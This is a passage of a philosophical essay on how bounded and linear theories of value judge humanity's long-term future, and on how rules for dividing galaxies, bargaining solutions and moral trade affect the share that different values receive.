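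Suppose that civilisations elsewhere have already created a million units of good. Humanity can then raise the total from 1,000,000 to at most 1,000,001, and the curve is almost perfectly straight over such a short stretch. Half the resources would yield 50.00003 per cent of what humanity could add. Someone with this view therefore has to judge humanity's options almost exactly as someone with a linear view would.

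The same thing happens to other theories that aren't simple sums. Average utilitarians, for example, rank worlds by average wellbeing. If N people already exist with an average wellbeing of a, adding m people with wellbeing w changes the average by m(w − a) ÷ (N + m). When N is enormous, this is almost exactly m(w − a) ÷ N, so each new person adds the same amount as the last. Average utilitarianism effectively becomes a critical-level view, with a as the critical level. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove results of this kind for a wide range of theories, and argue that real background populations may be large enough for these results to matter in practice.

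For bounded views, though, the result depends on the curve. A curve looks straight only over changes that are small compared with the distance over which its slope changes, and on some curves that distance doesn't grow with the background. On the curve 1 − e^(−x/0.01), for example, a larger background shrinks the value of everything humanity could add by the same factor, so half the resources still yield practically all of that value. The tanh function, which Forethought's paper against Maxipok gives as an example of a bounded curve, behaves almost the same way. With such curves, the argument works only if the ceiling is high enough for a whole universe of civilisations. That is a natural assumption if the ceiling really applies to the universe, because with a lower one, civilisations in distant galaxies could have used up nearly all the possible value before humans existed.

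This dependence on strangers is also the main objection to a universe-wide ceiling. It seems odd that the value of helping people today should depend on how well things went in another galaxy long ago. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was wonderful too, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. Its people can either modestly benefit everyone or take an action that benefits only a few, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling, so benefiting everyone adds almost nothing. If it was horrible, benefiting even a few people adds a lot. The second option may therefore be better.

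### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

Someone could avoid both the near-linearity and the dependence on what exists elsewhere by applying the ceiling only to the value humanity adds. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On these views, what matters is what we do inside our bubble, however many others there are.

But caring about the difference you make isn't the same as caring how good the world is. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, show this with a coin flip. Here is a version with definite numbers:

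| | World if heads | World if tails | Difference if heads | Difference if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | – | – |
| Option A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Option A leads to a world worth either 10 or 20, and option B to a world worth either 10 or 25, with equal chances in each case. Anyone who only wants the world to be good should choose B because it stochastically dominates A, meaning that B gives at least as high a chance of reaching any level of goodness and a higher chance of reaching some levels.

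Now the value of a difference has a ceiling of 1, because a difference of d is worth d ÷ (d + 10). Option A is worth 0.5 whichever way the coin lands. Option B is worth nothing on heads and 0.71 on tails, an average of 0.36, so A is better. A would still be better if the 25 were a million, because B would be worth less than 1 on tails and so less than 0.5 on average.

Greaves and colleagues argue that an aversion to risk in the difference one makes can't be a purely benevolent preference. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the argument works equally well against preferences that put an upper limit on the value of that difference.

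Defenders have tried to repair these views. One repair, proposed in the forum post *Better difference-making views*, is to sort the possible outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. In the post's example, doing nothing leads to 0 or 10, option A to 10 or 20, and option B to 10 or 25. If we compare worst with worst and best with best, A adds 10 in both cases while B adds 10 and 15, so B correctly wins. The post also suggests comparing every option with every other, instead of treating inaction as special. Most of the repairs create a new problem, because whether A is better than B can depend on whether some third option is available. Some could also favour risky bets even more strongly than ordinary expected value does, which is awkward for anyone who adopted a ceiling to avoid such bets.

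### Counting goods and bads together or apart

Suppose humanity can produce 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad, or 5 units of good and nothing bad. Let f(x) = x ÷ (1 + x) for net goods, and let its mirror image apply to bads, so that 1 unit of bad is worth −0.5. Then:

- with joint aggregation, the mixed future is worth f(10 − 1) = f(9) = 0.90;
- with separate aggregation, it is worth f(10) + f(−1) = 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41;
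- on both, the pure future is worth f(5) = 0.83.

Joint aggregation favours the larger future, which contains a flaw, while separate aggregation favours the smaller, flawless one. Because f flattens out, the last few goods in the larger future add hardly any value. Under separate aggregation, the first bad falls on the steepest part of the curve, so it outweighs those goods.

This makes a large difference at the scale of the universe. If one flourishing star system is the unit of good, a Common-sense utopia scores 0.5 and only just fails to be mostly great. If people settled all 10²² stars and used every system superbly except one, which was as bad as the utopia is good, the goods would be worth almost exactly 1 and the bad system −0.5, so half the value would be lost. With nine bad systems, only 0.1 would be left. If the world's present wealth of about $400 trillion represented all the stars,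 one bad system would be like spending four millionths of a cent on something terrible.

The table scores four futures this way. It assumes that people use each good system as well as possible. In the last column, each bad system subtracts 1, with no limit.

| Future | Linear | Joint | Separate, bads limited | Separate, bads unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good star system | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
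| One good galaxy | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| All stars good but one | about 1 | about 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 70% of stars good, 30% bad | 0.4 | about 1 | about 0 | −3 × 10²¹ |

Under joint aggregation, a civilisation that turned three in ten of its star systems into places of misery would still count as near-best. Under separate aggregation with a low ceiling, people can get the goods from a tiny fraction of the universe, but the whole value of the future then depends on eliminating bads almost completely.

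If bads mirror goods, one bad star system always subtracts exactly what the first good one added, so nobody with such a view can regard one utopian system as mostly great and one terrible system as a minor blemish. Raising the ceiling makes the view less absurd. If it takes a whole good galaxy to get halfway to the ceiling, it takes a galaxy's worth of bad to lose half the value, which is one part in twenty billion instead of one in 10²². But that is still a very strict standard for any future with many independent groups.

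Separate aggregation also requires a decision about what to count. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* objected that it is hard to say whether the units should be moments, whole lives or galaxies. If the units are lives, a happy person who once broke a leg counts only as a good, but if they are moments, the broken leg counts separately as a bad, and a large enough population of happy people will have enough bad moments to lose most of the value. A defender of separate aggregation could choose lives for this reason, since a civilisation in which nobody has a bad life is at least conceivable.

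In Forethought's paper against Maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi use a thought experiment to reject any meaningful limit on how bad a future can be. The whole solar system supports beings in excruciating, lifelong pain. Someone can leave it as it is, or use a technology that will either end it painlessly or make it ten times as large. If ten times as many victims are ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of a painless end is above 90 per cent. If badness were already close to a limit, a tenfold increase in suffering would hardly matter, so even a very small chance of a painless end would justify using the technology, which seems clearly wrong.

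### Objections to the forgiving view

Joint aggregation has an odd consequence even without a lower limit. If a future contains a million galaxies of misery and just enough galaxies of happiness to balance them, its total value is zero, the same as extinction. Adding a Common-sense utopia around a single star would then make the whole future near-best, provided that utopia would have been near-best on its own. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this scale tipping. It is hard to believe that one star system could make so much difference to a universe containing so much misery.

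The same commenter proposed avoiding this by defining a world's value as the average wellbeing of its inhabitants multiplied by a function of their number that levels off. One happy star system barely changes the average across millions of galaxies, so it no longer decides which world is better. MacAskill replied that Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a view of this kind, and agreed that it avoids the problem. But the ceiling would still have to apply to the difference humanity makes, or the view would be linear in practice, and extinction would probably still look attractive.

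It would also be harder to satisfy than it seems, because it limits how much value can come from adding more people but not how much can come from making each life better. If engineered minds could be a hundred times as happy as the people in a Common-sense utopia, the utopia could score no more than 0.01.

The most serious objection is that such views can imply that extinction is better than survival, and it applies to separate aggregation as well. Suppose a Common-sense utopia is close to the upper limit on value, but badness has no limit. The best future is then only slightly better than one good star system, while the worst could be as bad as 10²² terrible ones. If the chance of that worst future is more than about one in 10²², humanity's survival has negative expected value. Few people who have thought about it would put the chance that low. MacAskill and Assadi note in Forethought's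 paper that promoting extinction might then be one of the best things anyone could do.

Someone with this view could reply that killing everyone would be a monstrous violation of their rights, whatever the expected value. They could add that extinction might not prevent the misery, because aliens could settle our part of the universe and be more likely than us to fill it with suffering. These replies give reasons not to end the world, but they don't explain why someone who thinks the future could be nearly perfect should still hope, on balance, that it won't happen.

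Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easily satisfied views are only a small share of the possible views, and not very plausible. The second claim matters more, since one view could be right however many alternatives philosophers can describe. The paradox of the devil's tickets weakens that claim by showing that every theory of how to value gambles has some repugnant consequence. Linear views require people to prefer a 0.001 per cent chance of a vast future to a guaranteed paradise. It isn't obvious that this is easier to accept than scale tipping. The attraction of extinction seems worse to me than either, and it counts against every view that limits the value of good things but not the badness of bad ones.

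The conclusion is also a problem for the hopeful case for fair pluralism. In the bargain described earlier, most people are nearly satisfied with the Milky Way and let the utilitarians have the rest. If their satisfaction expresses a moral view about the whole future, that view needs to aggregate jointly, because with separate aggregation a single terrible star system in somebody else's galaxy could spoil the result for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to think that further reflection would make people's moral views easier to satisfy. But many people may care only about their own families, communities and worlds, and have no view about the total value of the universe. They could be satisfied with one galaxy without solving any of these problems.

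### Diminishing returns for utilitarians

Even classical utilitarians, whose view is in theory linear in resources, might value each extra galaxy less than the last. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise this possibility against their own argument. The discussion so far has assumed that utilitarians would fill their galaxies with happy minds, but they might have more ambitious aims.

One possible goal is to create an infinite amount of value. Nobody knows whether this is possible, so a civilisation would try the most promising method first and then turn to less likely ones. Suppose each method takes a tenth of the resources, the best has a 1 per cent chance of success, and each later method has a tenth of the chance of the one before it. The first tenth of the resources would provide about 90 per cent of the total chance of success.

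Another is acausal trade, in which civilisations too far apart to communicate cooperate by reasoning about what the others would do in return. Some of these civilisations might control far more resources than humanity, or even infinite resources. Utilitarians could also try to trade with beings who may be running our world as a simulation. In both cases, utilitarians would start with the most valuable or most likely partners, so each further galaxy would go towards a less promising deal.

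If returns diminish this steeply, a small group of utilitarians could get most of what they want from a small share of the universe, so they would lose little under a fair division. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that the target would still be narrow, because somebody would have to devote resources to something very specific and unusual, such as creating infinite value. It is also unclear whether returns would diminish. Some ways of representing infinite quantities allow one infinite amount of value to be larger than another, so a utilitarian who could produce infinite value would still want as many galaxies as possible to produce more.

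## How resources are divided and what share each set of values gets

A group whose values are linear in resources can't score higher than the share of the galaxies it controls, unless other people happen to make things it values. An easily satisfied group can score close to 1 with almost any share above zero. The same rule for dividing space can therefore serve one kind of group well and another badly, and some rules that treat all groups alike are bad for nearly all of them.

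### A hundred groups and ten thousand galaxies

Suppose a hundred equal-sized groups are about to divide 10,000 identical galaxies. Nobody has reached the galaxies yet, so the groups are dividing claims to them. MacAskill also imagines the main bargaining happening before people have settled much of space.

Ninety of the groups need very little. To each of them, g galaxies are worth g ÷ (g + 0.01), so one galaxy gives a score of 0.99 and a hundred give 0.9999. The other ten groups hold linear views, and each wants something different, such as bliss, wisdom or shrines to its god. Each is indifferent to what the other groups make, so its score is the fraction of the 10,000 galaxies that it controls.

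If the groups divide the galaxies equally, each gets 100. Before any trade, the ninety groups have nearly everything they could want, and each of the ten linear groups has 1 per cent of its maximum. The average score across the hundred groups is 0.90. But if one of the linear views is correct, the future scores 0.01.

### Dividing by headcount, speed, power or votes

An advantage of equal shares per person is that they can be calculated without knowing anyone's values. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argued that fairness requires everyone to get some of the benefit of AI far more capable than humans, because all living people bear some of the risk of creating it, including a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of it. This supports a share for everybody, though not necessarily an equal one. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in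 *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, reached a similar proposal from economics. They think that if human skills lose most of their market value while capital earns extraordinary returns, the least disruptive remedy may be a one-time, gradual distribution of tradeable rights to unclaimed space resources.

If nobody agrees on a rule, the likely default is first come, first served. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races to grab resources beyond Earth among the challenges that advanced AI may bring. According to *How to make the future better*, a later essay in MacAskill's series, a single country or company could use a temporary technological lead to seize the solar system's unowned resources, and so make its advantage permanent. In the example, a group that took everything would score 1 and could leave the other 99 with 0. A group with linear values would probably win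 such a race, whether or not its values were good, because it gains from every galaxy it reaches, while a group that wants one galaxy has little reason to race for ten thousand.

Dividing resources in proportion to existing power gives each group roughly what it could expect to win in a fight, without the destruction. Suppose one linear group holds half the power and the other 99 groups hold equal parts of the rest. The strong group gets 5,000 galaxies and scores 0.5, while each of the others gets about 50. Compared with equal shares, this halves the scores of the other nine linear groups, to 0.005, but the scores of the remaining 90 groups barely change, at 0.9998.

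Under majority rule, the linear groups' share would depend almost entirely on the goodwill of the ninety easily satisfied groups. The ninety could vote themselves all the galaxies, 111 each, and leave the linear groups with nothing, although this would raise their own scores by only 0.00001. They could also keep one galaxy each and let the linear groups have the remaining 9,910, which would give each of the ten linear groups a score of 0.099 and lower the score of each of the ninety by less than 0.01. Easily satisfied groups aren't completely safe either, because any 51 groups could outvote the other 49 and take their galaxies.

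### A certain share or a chance of everything

The groups could also draw lots, with the winner taking all 10,000 galaxies. To a linear group, a 1 per cent chance of everything is worth 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, the same as a certain 100 galaxies. To an easily satisfied group, the lottery is also worth 0.01, but a certain 100 galaxies is worth 0.9999, so it would refuse any lottery that gave it less than a 99.99 per cent chance of winning.

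Ordinary preferences about power look more like those of the ninety. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten people's lives. They also point out that in a very rich world, many aims would cost almost nothing to achieve. A state might become so wealthy that 0.1 per cent of its income could give everyone on Earth an excellent life. Whether it then gave away 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent might not matter much, but giving something rather than nothing would matter enormously. They conclude that when values that take few resources to satisfy have a little support and no direct opposition, the priority is to make sure those values get more than zero.

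A guaranteed minimum prevents most of the value lost in the lottery. If every group gets one galaxy and they draw lots for the other 9,900, a linear group's expected score is still 0.01, and each of the ninety non-linear groups scores at least 0.99 whatever the result.

Someone who doesn't know which moral view is correct should therefore prefer equal shares to a lottery for everything. Equal shares are no worse in expectation if a linear view is correct, and far better if an easily satisfied one is. A future gains no extra value by passing the halfway mark and counting as mostly great. So although the lottery gives each linear view a 1 per cent chance of a perfect future, and equal shares give it no chance of even a mostly great one, this is a reason to prefer the lottery only for someone who cares whether the future counts as mostly great.

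### An auction with equal budgets

In a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, everyone gets the same amount of artificial money, and prices adjust until people's purchases exactly use up what is on offer. *Fair Allocation through Competitive Equilibrium from Generic Incomes*, by Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen, introduces the idea with two food banks dividing a donation of food, and traces it to the economists Duncan Foley and Hal Varian. Foley proposed in 1967 that a division is equitable if nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own. Varian's *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (1974) called a division fair if it is both equitable in this sense and efficient, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The equilibrium is equitable because anyone who preferred another person's bundle could have bought it with the same money.

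In the example, the auction reproduces the equal division because the galaxies are all alike and the tokens can't buy anything else. Even a group that hardly wants its hundredth galaxy has no better use for its last few tokens. The result would change if the galaxies differed. For example, a group that cared only about nearby ones could spend its whole budget on those, and groups that didn't mind the distance could buy remote ones cheaply.

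### Two bargaining solutions

The mathematician John Nash took a different approach, asking what two rational people would agree on if they bargained equally well and each knew the other's preferences. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave each person a utility of zero if they fail to cooperate, and set four conditions for a solution:

- no available outcome is better for both;
- if their positions are symmetrical, both gain equally;
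- changing the units of either person's utility makes no difference;
- if they would choose a certain outcome from a wide range of options, they still choose it when some of the other options disappear.

The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the outcome with the largest product of the two gains. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter belongings such as a book, a ball, a pen and a knife. The solution leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5, for a product of 60. Each person's units are arbitrary, so Bill's larger gain doesn't mean he gets the better bargain.

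With more than two parties, the usual extension is to choose the division that maximizes the product of everyone's gains. Suppose nobody in the example gets any galaxies unless all hundred groups agree. From an equal division, moving one galaxy from an easily satisfied group to a linear group lowers the first group's score by about one part in a million and raises the second's by one part in a hundred, so the product rises. The product is largest when each of the ninety easily satisfied groups has about 3 galaxies and a score of 0.997, and each of the ten linear groups has about 972 galaxies and a score of 0.097.

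This is nearly ten times as much as a linear group gets from equal shares, and the ninety lose almost nothing. But the division fails the envy test, because each of the ninety would still slightly prefer 972 galaxies to 3. People may also object that the rule gives some groups three hundred times as much as others simply because they are harder to satisfy.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed another solution for two parties, in which each gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained, and that fraction is as high as the available resources allow. They replaced Nash's condition about disappearing options with a requirement that a party never ends up worse off because new possibilities have opened up in its favour. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, adapted this solution for more than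 two parties by raising the lowest fraction as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

The equal-fractions rule, though it sounds fair, gives a very bad result in the example. Because the ten linear groups are competing for the same galaxies, they can't all score more than 0.10, so every group has to score about 0.10. The other ninety groups get a tenth of a galaxy in total. Compared with Nash's solution, each of them loses nine-tenths of its score so that each linear group can have 28 more galaxies. The ninety would also have a strong reason to lie, because if they all claimed to have linear views and were believed, the rule would give every group 100 galaxies.

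The table shows the scores under each rule. For the two bargaining solutions, it assumes that nobody gets anything without a deal.

| Rule | Each linear group | Each easily satisfied group |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.01 | 0.9999 |
| First come, first served, with one winner | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |
| Shares by power, one linear group holding half | 0.5 for the strongest, 0.005 for the rest | 0.9998 |
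| Majority rule, the ninety voting together | 0 to 0.099 | 0.99 or more |
| Lottery for everything | 0.01 on average | 0.01 on average |
| Auction with equal budgets | 0.01 | 0.9999 |
| Nash | 0.097 | 0.997 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If each of the ten linear groups sees no value in what the others make, no rule that treats the groups alike can give any of them an expected score above 0.10. So if one of these groups holds the correct view, a better rule can raise the score from 0.01 to about 0.10 at most.

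### What happens if the talks fail

Nash's solution depends on what each party would have without an agreement, which in the calculation above was nothing. Suppose instead that each group has a legal right to 100 galaxies if the talks fail. Any transfer would then leave some group slightly worse off than its fallback, so no bargain is possible and each linear group stays at 0.01. The right to an equal share protects every group from a bad deal, but here it also leaves the linear groups with only a tenth of what they would otherwise get. To get more galaxies, they would need to offer the other ninety groups something else in return.

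The fallback could instead be war. Suppose the strongest linear group could seize 5,000 galaxies, and the fighting would ruin the other 5,000. That group will not accept less than 5,000, so the bargain only divides what the war would have destroyed. Under Nash's solution, the strongest group gets about 5,480 galaxies and each of the other nine linear groups gets 480. The other ninety groups still get about 2 galaxies each and score 0.995.

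So a bargain between formally equal parties can reproduce the balance of power almost exactly. This matters much more to linear groups than to the others. If the strongest group happened to hold the correct linear view, the future would score 0.55, which just counts as mostly great. Otherwise, it would score at most 0.05.

### When the bargain takes place

Power can shift, so the terms people accept depend on when they negotiate. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a deal between the United States and China before either has AI powerful enough to dominate the other. Each starts with 10 units of resources. Without a deal, each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or 1, whereas a deal guarantees each of them 5,000.

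If a country values resources by their order of magnitude, so that going from 10 to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000, the gamble is worth as much to it as a certain 100 units:

½ × log 10,000 + ½ × log 1 = log 100

The deal is worth fifty times as many units as the gamble. But a country with linear values values the gamble at 5,000.5 units, so it gains nothing from the deal. Attitudes to risk largely determine whether powerful groups will agree to share.

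Even with the logarithmic values, an equal split appeals to both sides only while each thinks its chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent. Once the likely winner is clear, it has little reason to share equally. A deal made in time could still collapse later if one side became strong enough to take everything. Forethought suggests that the two countries could agree to grow in step, each monitoring the other, so that neither gets far enough ahead for a betrayal to succeed. Nuclear arms treaties such as SALT and START relied on roughly this idea, with satellites and on-site inspections to check that each side complied. But the tools for monitoring and enforcing an early deal between the two countries would be relatively untested. Dividing resources between two governments would probably be better than leaving everything to one, but a moral minority in either country could still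 get nothing.

Individuals could also make early deals. In another of the paper's examples, Bill cares about space resources more linearly than Beth does. Beth agrees to pay Bill if people can privately own resources in space by 2060, and Bill agrees to pay Beth if they can't. Beth gives up part of a possible enormous fortune to insure herself against not getting it, while Bill gets more if there are galaxies to buy. If many people made such deals, linear views would start with a larger share of space than they would get from equal division.

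Wealth may also change what people want. MacAskill notes that in a Nash bargain today, many people might get most of what they want from goods they would soon have enough of. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants may be linear and so much harder to satisfy. If all ninety easily satisfied groups developed linear wants before bargaining began, Nash's solution would give every group 100 galaxies, and the original ten would score 0.01 instead of 0.097. An early bargain might avoid this, unless the ninety foresaw the change and held out for more.

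Another reason to bargain early is that nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection, so people might now agree to follow a widely accepted way of reflecting that they would reject once they knew where it led. But an early bargain could also make people's values permanent when they have hardly started to reflect on them. The safest agreements would probably guarantee everyone a share of resources and let them change their minds about how to use it.

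### Whether reflection would bring people together

The example gives each view one share in a hundred, but the best values might have far more support, especially if people had good advice and plenty of time to think. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says he was surprised by how many people expect most of humanity to converge on the best values. Some of them don't believe in objective moral truth, and many think even a world ruled by one person would have a good chance of reaching a near-best future.

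Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence on that scale is unlikely, because most people with power would have to both find the correct view and act on it. Present agreement is poor evidence that they would, partly because people have strong reasons to conform. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the Mormon Church's president announced a new revelation and the church gave up polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could diverge as they do more, just as two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

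The moral progress of recent centuries is better evidence, but it has limits. We judge the past by modern values, so history naturally seems to have moved in the right direction. Many of the clearest improvements also happened because oppressed groups protested, went on strike and persuaded others. The chickens that people slaughter, about 200 million a day, can't do that, and neither can people who will exist only if we create them, or digital minds designed never to complain.

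Advanced AI could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which cause much moral disagreement. But people would still choose their advisers, as politicians do now, and might ask only how to pursue the values they already have. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would spend the money on strangers instead, but you would probably still buy the present.

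If moral realists are right that there is a correct moral view, careful thinkers could converge on it, but it may seem alien to most people. Philosophers disagree about whether sincerely believing that something is wrong necessarily motivates a person, at least somewhat, to avoid it. If it does, people may avoid learning moral truths that would require sacrifices. Otherwise, they may accept those truths without acting on them, as many people now agree that they ought to give more to charity but don't.

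If there are no objective moral facts, and the best view for you is the one you would reach after ideal reflection, then what is good is closer to what you could come to want, but different people have less reason to reach the same view. Even two classical utilitarians would need to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of experience have the most of it, and what sort of brain or computer produces it most efficiently. Without moral facts to guide them, agreeing on all of this would be an extremely unlikely coincidence. They might also disagree about how to reflect, for example about how much to trust their first intuitions and how far to follow an argument.

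One good reply is that people who want to do whatever is right, and admit that they don't know what it is, could pool their evidence and move closer together. But this works only if they start with similar ideas about what counts as evidence, and it has no effect on people who simply want to build temples or protect their nation. Another comes from readers who told Moorhouse and MacAskill that after reflection they would still want other people to get what they want, which would make exact agreement less necessary. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that everyone may change beyond recognition by then, and compare this hope to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be their best friend for ever.

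The comparison is a little unfair, since respect for other people's choices is one of the values most likely to appeal to people who have to live together. Still, a person can respect a neighbour's use of a galaxy without thinking it produces close to the most value possible.

If the target is narrow, Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs, because shared human nature isn't precise enough to lead everyone to it. They think it more likely either that something about morality itself would draw many kinds of minds towards the correct view, or that hardly anyone would converge at all. Averaging these possibilities can mislead. If there were a 20 per cent chance that half of all people would adopt the best values and an 80 per cent chance that almost nobody would, the expected share would be 10 per cent, but the actual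 share would be very unlikely to be close to that.

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial convergence, where a minority finds the correct view and wants to spend most of its resources on it. By a minority they mean at least one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today. If twenty billion galaxies were divided equally among people, one in a million would control 20,000 of them. That is a huge territory, but only a millionth of what could be used under a linear view.

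### Whether abundance makes people generous

A minority could control much more than its headcount suggests if rich people turned to altruism once they had everything they wanted for themselves. MacAskill expresses this with a quasilinear utility function:

U(x, y) = f(x) + y

Here x is what a person spends on themselves and y is what they spend on others. Each extra unit of x adds less value than the one before, while each unit of y adds the same amount. Suppose f(x) is 100 ln x, with amounts in thousands of dollars. The person then does best by spending the first $100,000 on themselves and giving away the rest. With an income of $100,000 they give nothing, with $200,000 they give half, and with $10 million they give 99 per cent. As income rises, even a weak concern for others eventually accounts for almost all of the person's spending.

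The argument implies that very rich people will spend mostly on whatever they tire of least, but this need not be altruistic. Someone may think that 2,000 years of bliss would be twice as good for them as 1,000, or that 2,000 blissful copies of themselves would be twice as good as 1,000. Others may want to collect galaxies, or to own more galaxy-sized works of art than their rivals. Even selfless people may spend everything on a mistaken ideology.

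Today's billionaires together own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away perhaps $50 billion a year, only about 6 per cent of that income. Across the population, richer people don't seem to give a noticeably larger proportion of what they have than poorer people do, and in rich countries they may give a smaller one.

The 6 per cent figure may understate billionaires' generosity, because it compares their giving with all of their investment income, most of which they reinvest. MacAskill estimates that their giving is perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend, though he stresses that their consumption is hard to estimate. They may also later give some of the reinvested wealth to charity. However, future technology could give them many more ways to spend money on themselves, such as buying extra centuries of life or blissful copies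 of themselves.

Patience might help altruists as well. People who want to benefit future generations have more reason to save than people who want to enjoy their money now, and savings grow. Over a long enough period, patient people could own most of the world's wealth. But these people might not be altruists, since a patient dynasty or sect would grow rich in the same way. There also may not be enough time for savings to grow that much, if people divide up space within a few decades of developing advanced AI.

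Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people will probably spend a larger share of resources altruistically than they do now, but that this may not be most resources and may not go to the right things. The evidence is weak, but this seems a fair reading of it.

### From one person in N to ten in N

For a linear view, its share among other linear views matters most, because the easily satisfied groups need so few galaxies. In what they call a rough guess, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that if one person in N has altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, about ten in every N people with roughly linear preferences of any kind will be altruists.

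The factor of ten follows if all the altruists have linear preferences and about one person in ten has linear preferences of some kind. In the example, ten of the hundred groups have linear preferences, so a view held by one group in a hundred is held by one in ten of the groups competing for most of the galaxies. If these groups divided nearly all the galaxies equally, the future would be mostly great on a given view only if more than one person in twenty held it. A view held by one person in a thousand would get about 1 per cent of the galaxies, and a view held by one in a million would get about 0.001 per cent.

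The guess of a factor of ten could be too low or too high. Few people today want anything on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually altruistic, so the factor might be higher. But it covers all altruists, including those who don't hold the correct view. If they split evenly among five incompatible linear views, each view gets only a fifth of their share. Wealth and reflection could also give many more people linear wants. If everybody ended up with them, the factor would fall to one, and a view held by one person in a hundred would get 1 per cent of the galaxies.

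## What trade adds when groups want different things

In the example of a hundred groups and 10,000 galaxies, equal division leaves each of the ten linear groups with a score of 0.01, while each of the ninety easily satisfied groups has about 99 galaxies it hardly needs. The ninety could trade these galaxies if the linear groups had something to offer in return.

### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farmed animals. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to Paul's cause if he stops eating meat. Neither changes their moral views, but Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor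 in exchange for a slightly less convenient diet, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

People can trade even if they are directly opposed. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. If the donations would cancel out, both should prefer to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. Even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, the deal can still work. Each then sees the two opposed donations as equivalent to a net $500 for their own side, so both should accept if they think a dollar for Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar for their campaign.

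In what Ord calls mixed moral trade, only one party has a moral reason to trade, as when Victoria pays a stranger to give up meat. Many sales of galaxies would probably be like this, with a buyer who wants to fill them with something good and a seller who just wants a nicer life.

Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, had already made a similar argument about groups competing for power. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end suffering in the wild even if most habitats disappear. They are racing to build the first AI with general human-level abilities, and the winner will control the future. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

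They could instead agree to remove 60 per cent of the wild animals that suffer, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't need, and to keep some of every species. The ecologists might consider this outcome 60 per cent as good as winning, so both sides would be certain to get 60 per cent of the value of winning. The compromise works because the ecologists care much more about some parts of nature than others.

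Some groups would rather fight than compromise. If a group valued a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size, a brain made from all the available matter, M, would be worth M² to it, and one made from half would be worth M²/4. An even chance of getting everything would be worth M²/2, twice as much as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. A more common problem is that compromises, like the bargains described earlier, reflect power, so people who want a fair result have to agree on fair shares before they trade.

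### Trust, lies and reluctance

Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle, and distinguishes two kinds of trust. Factual trust is confidence that the other person is keeping the bargain. Victoria can't watch all of Paul's meals, but friends can trust each other, donors can show receipts, and strangers can put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat. Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other person wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. If Paul was going to become a vegetarian anyway, Victoria's money has bought nothing, and even Paul may not know whether he would have become one without it.

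Trade can also reward bad behaviour. Someone who cares nothing for animals might start eating meat, hoping that others will pay him to stop. A group with no use for a distant galaxy could announce grand plans for it just to raise the price. Ord replies that people would stop making offers if they thought the offers did more harm than good. That limits the damage if buyers notice the harm, but they would then also miss out on good trades.

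Actual markets for moral trade have been small. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites helped Ralph Nader's supporters in swing states swap votes with Al Gore's supporters in safe states, so that Gore gained votes where they mattered and Nader lost none overall. A federal appeals court later ruled that such swaps were legal. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to match Republican donations with Democratic ones and send both to charity, but it closed before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved legal questions.

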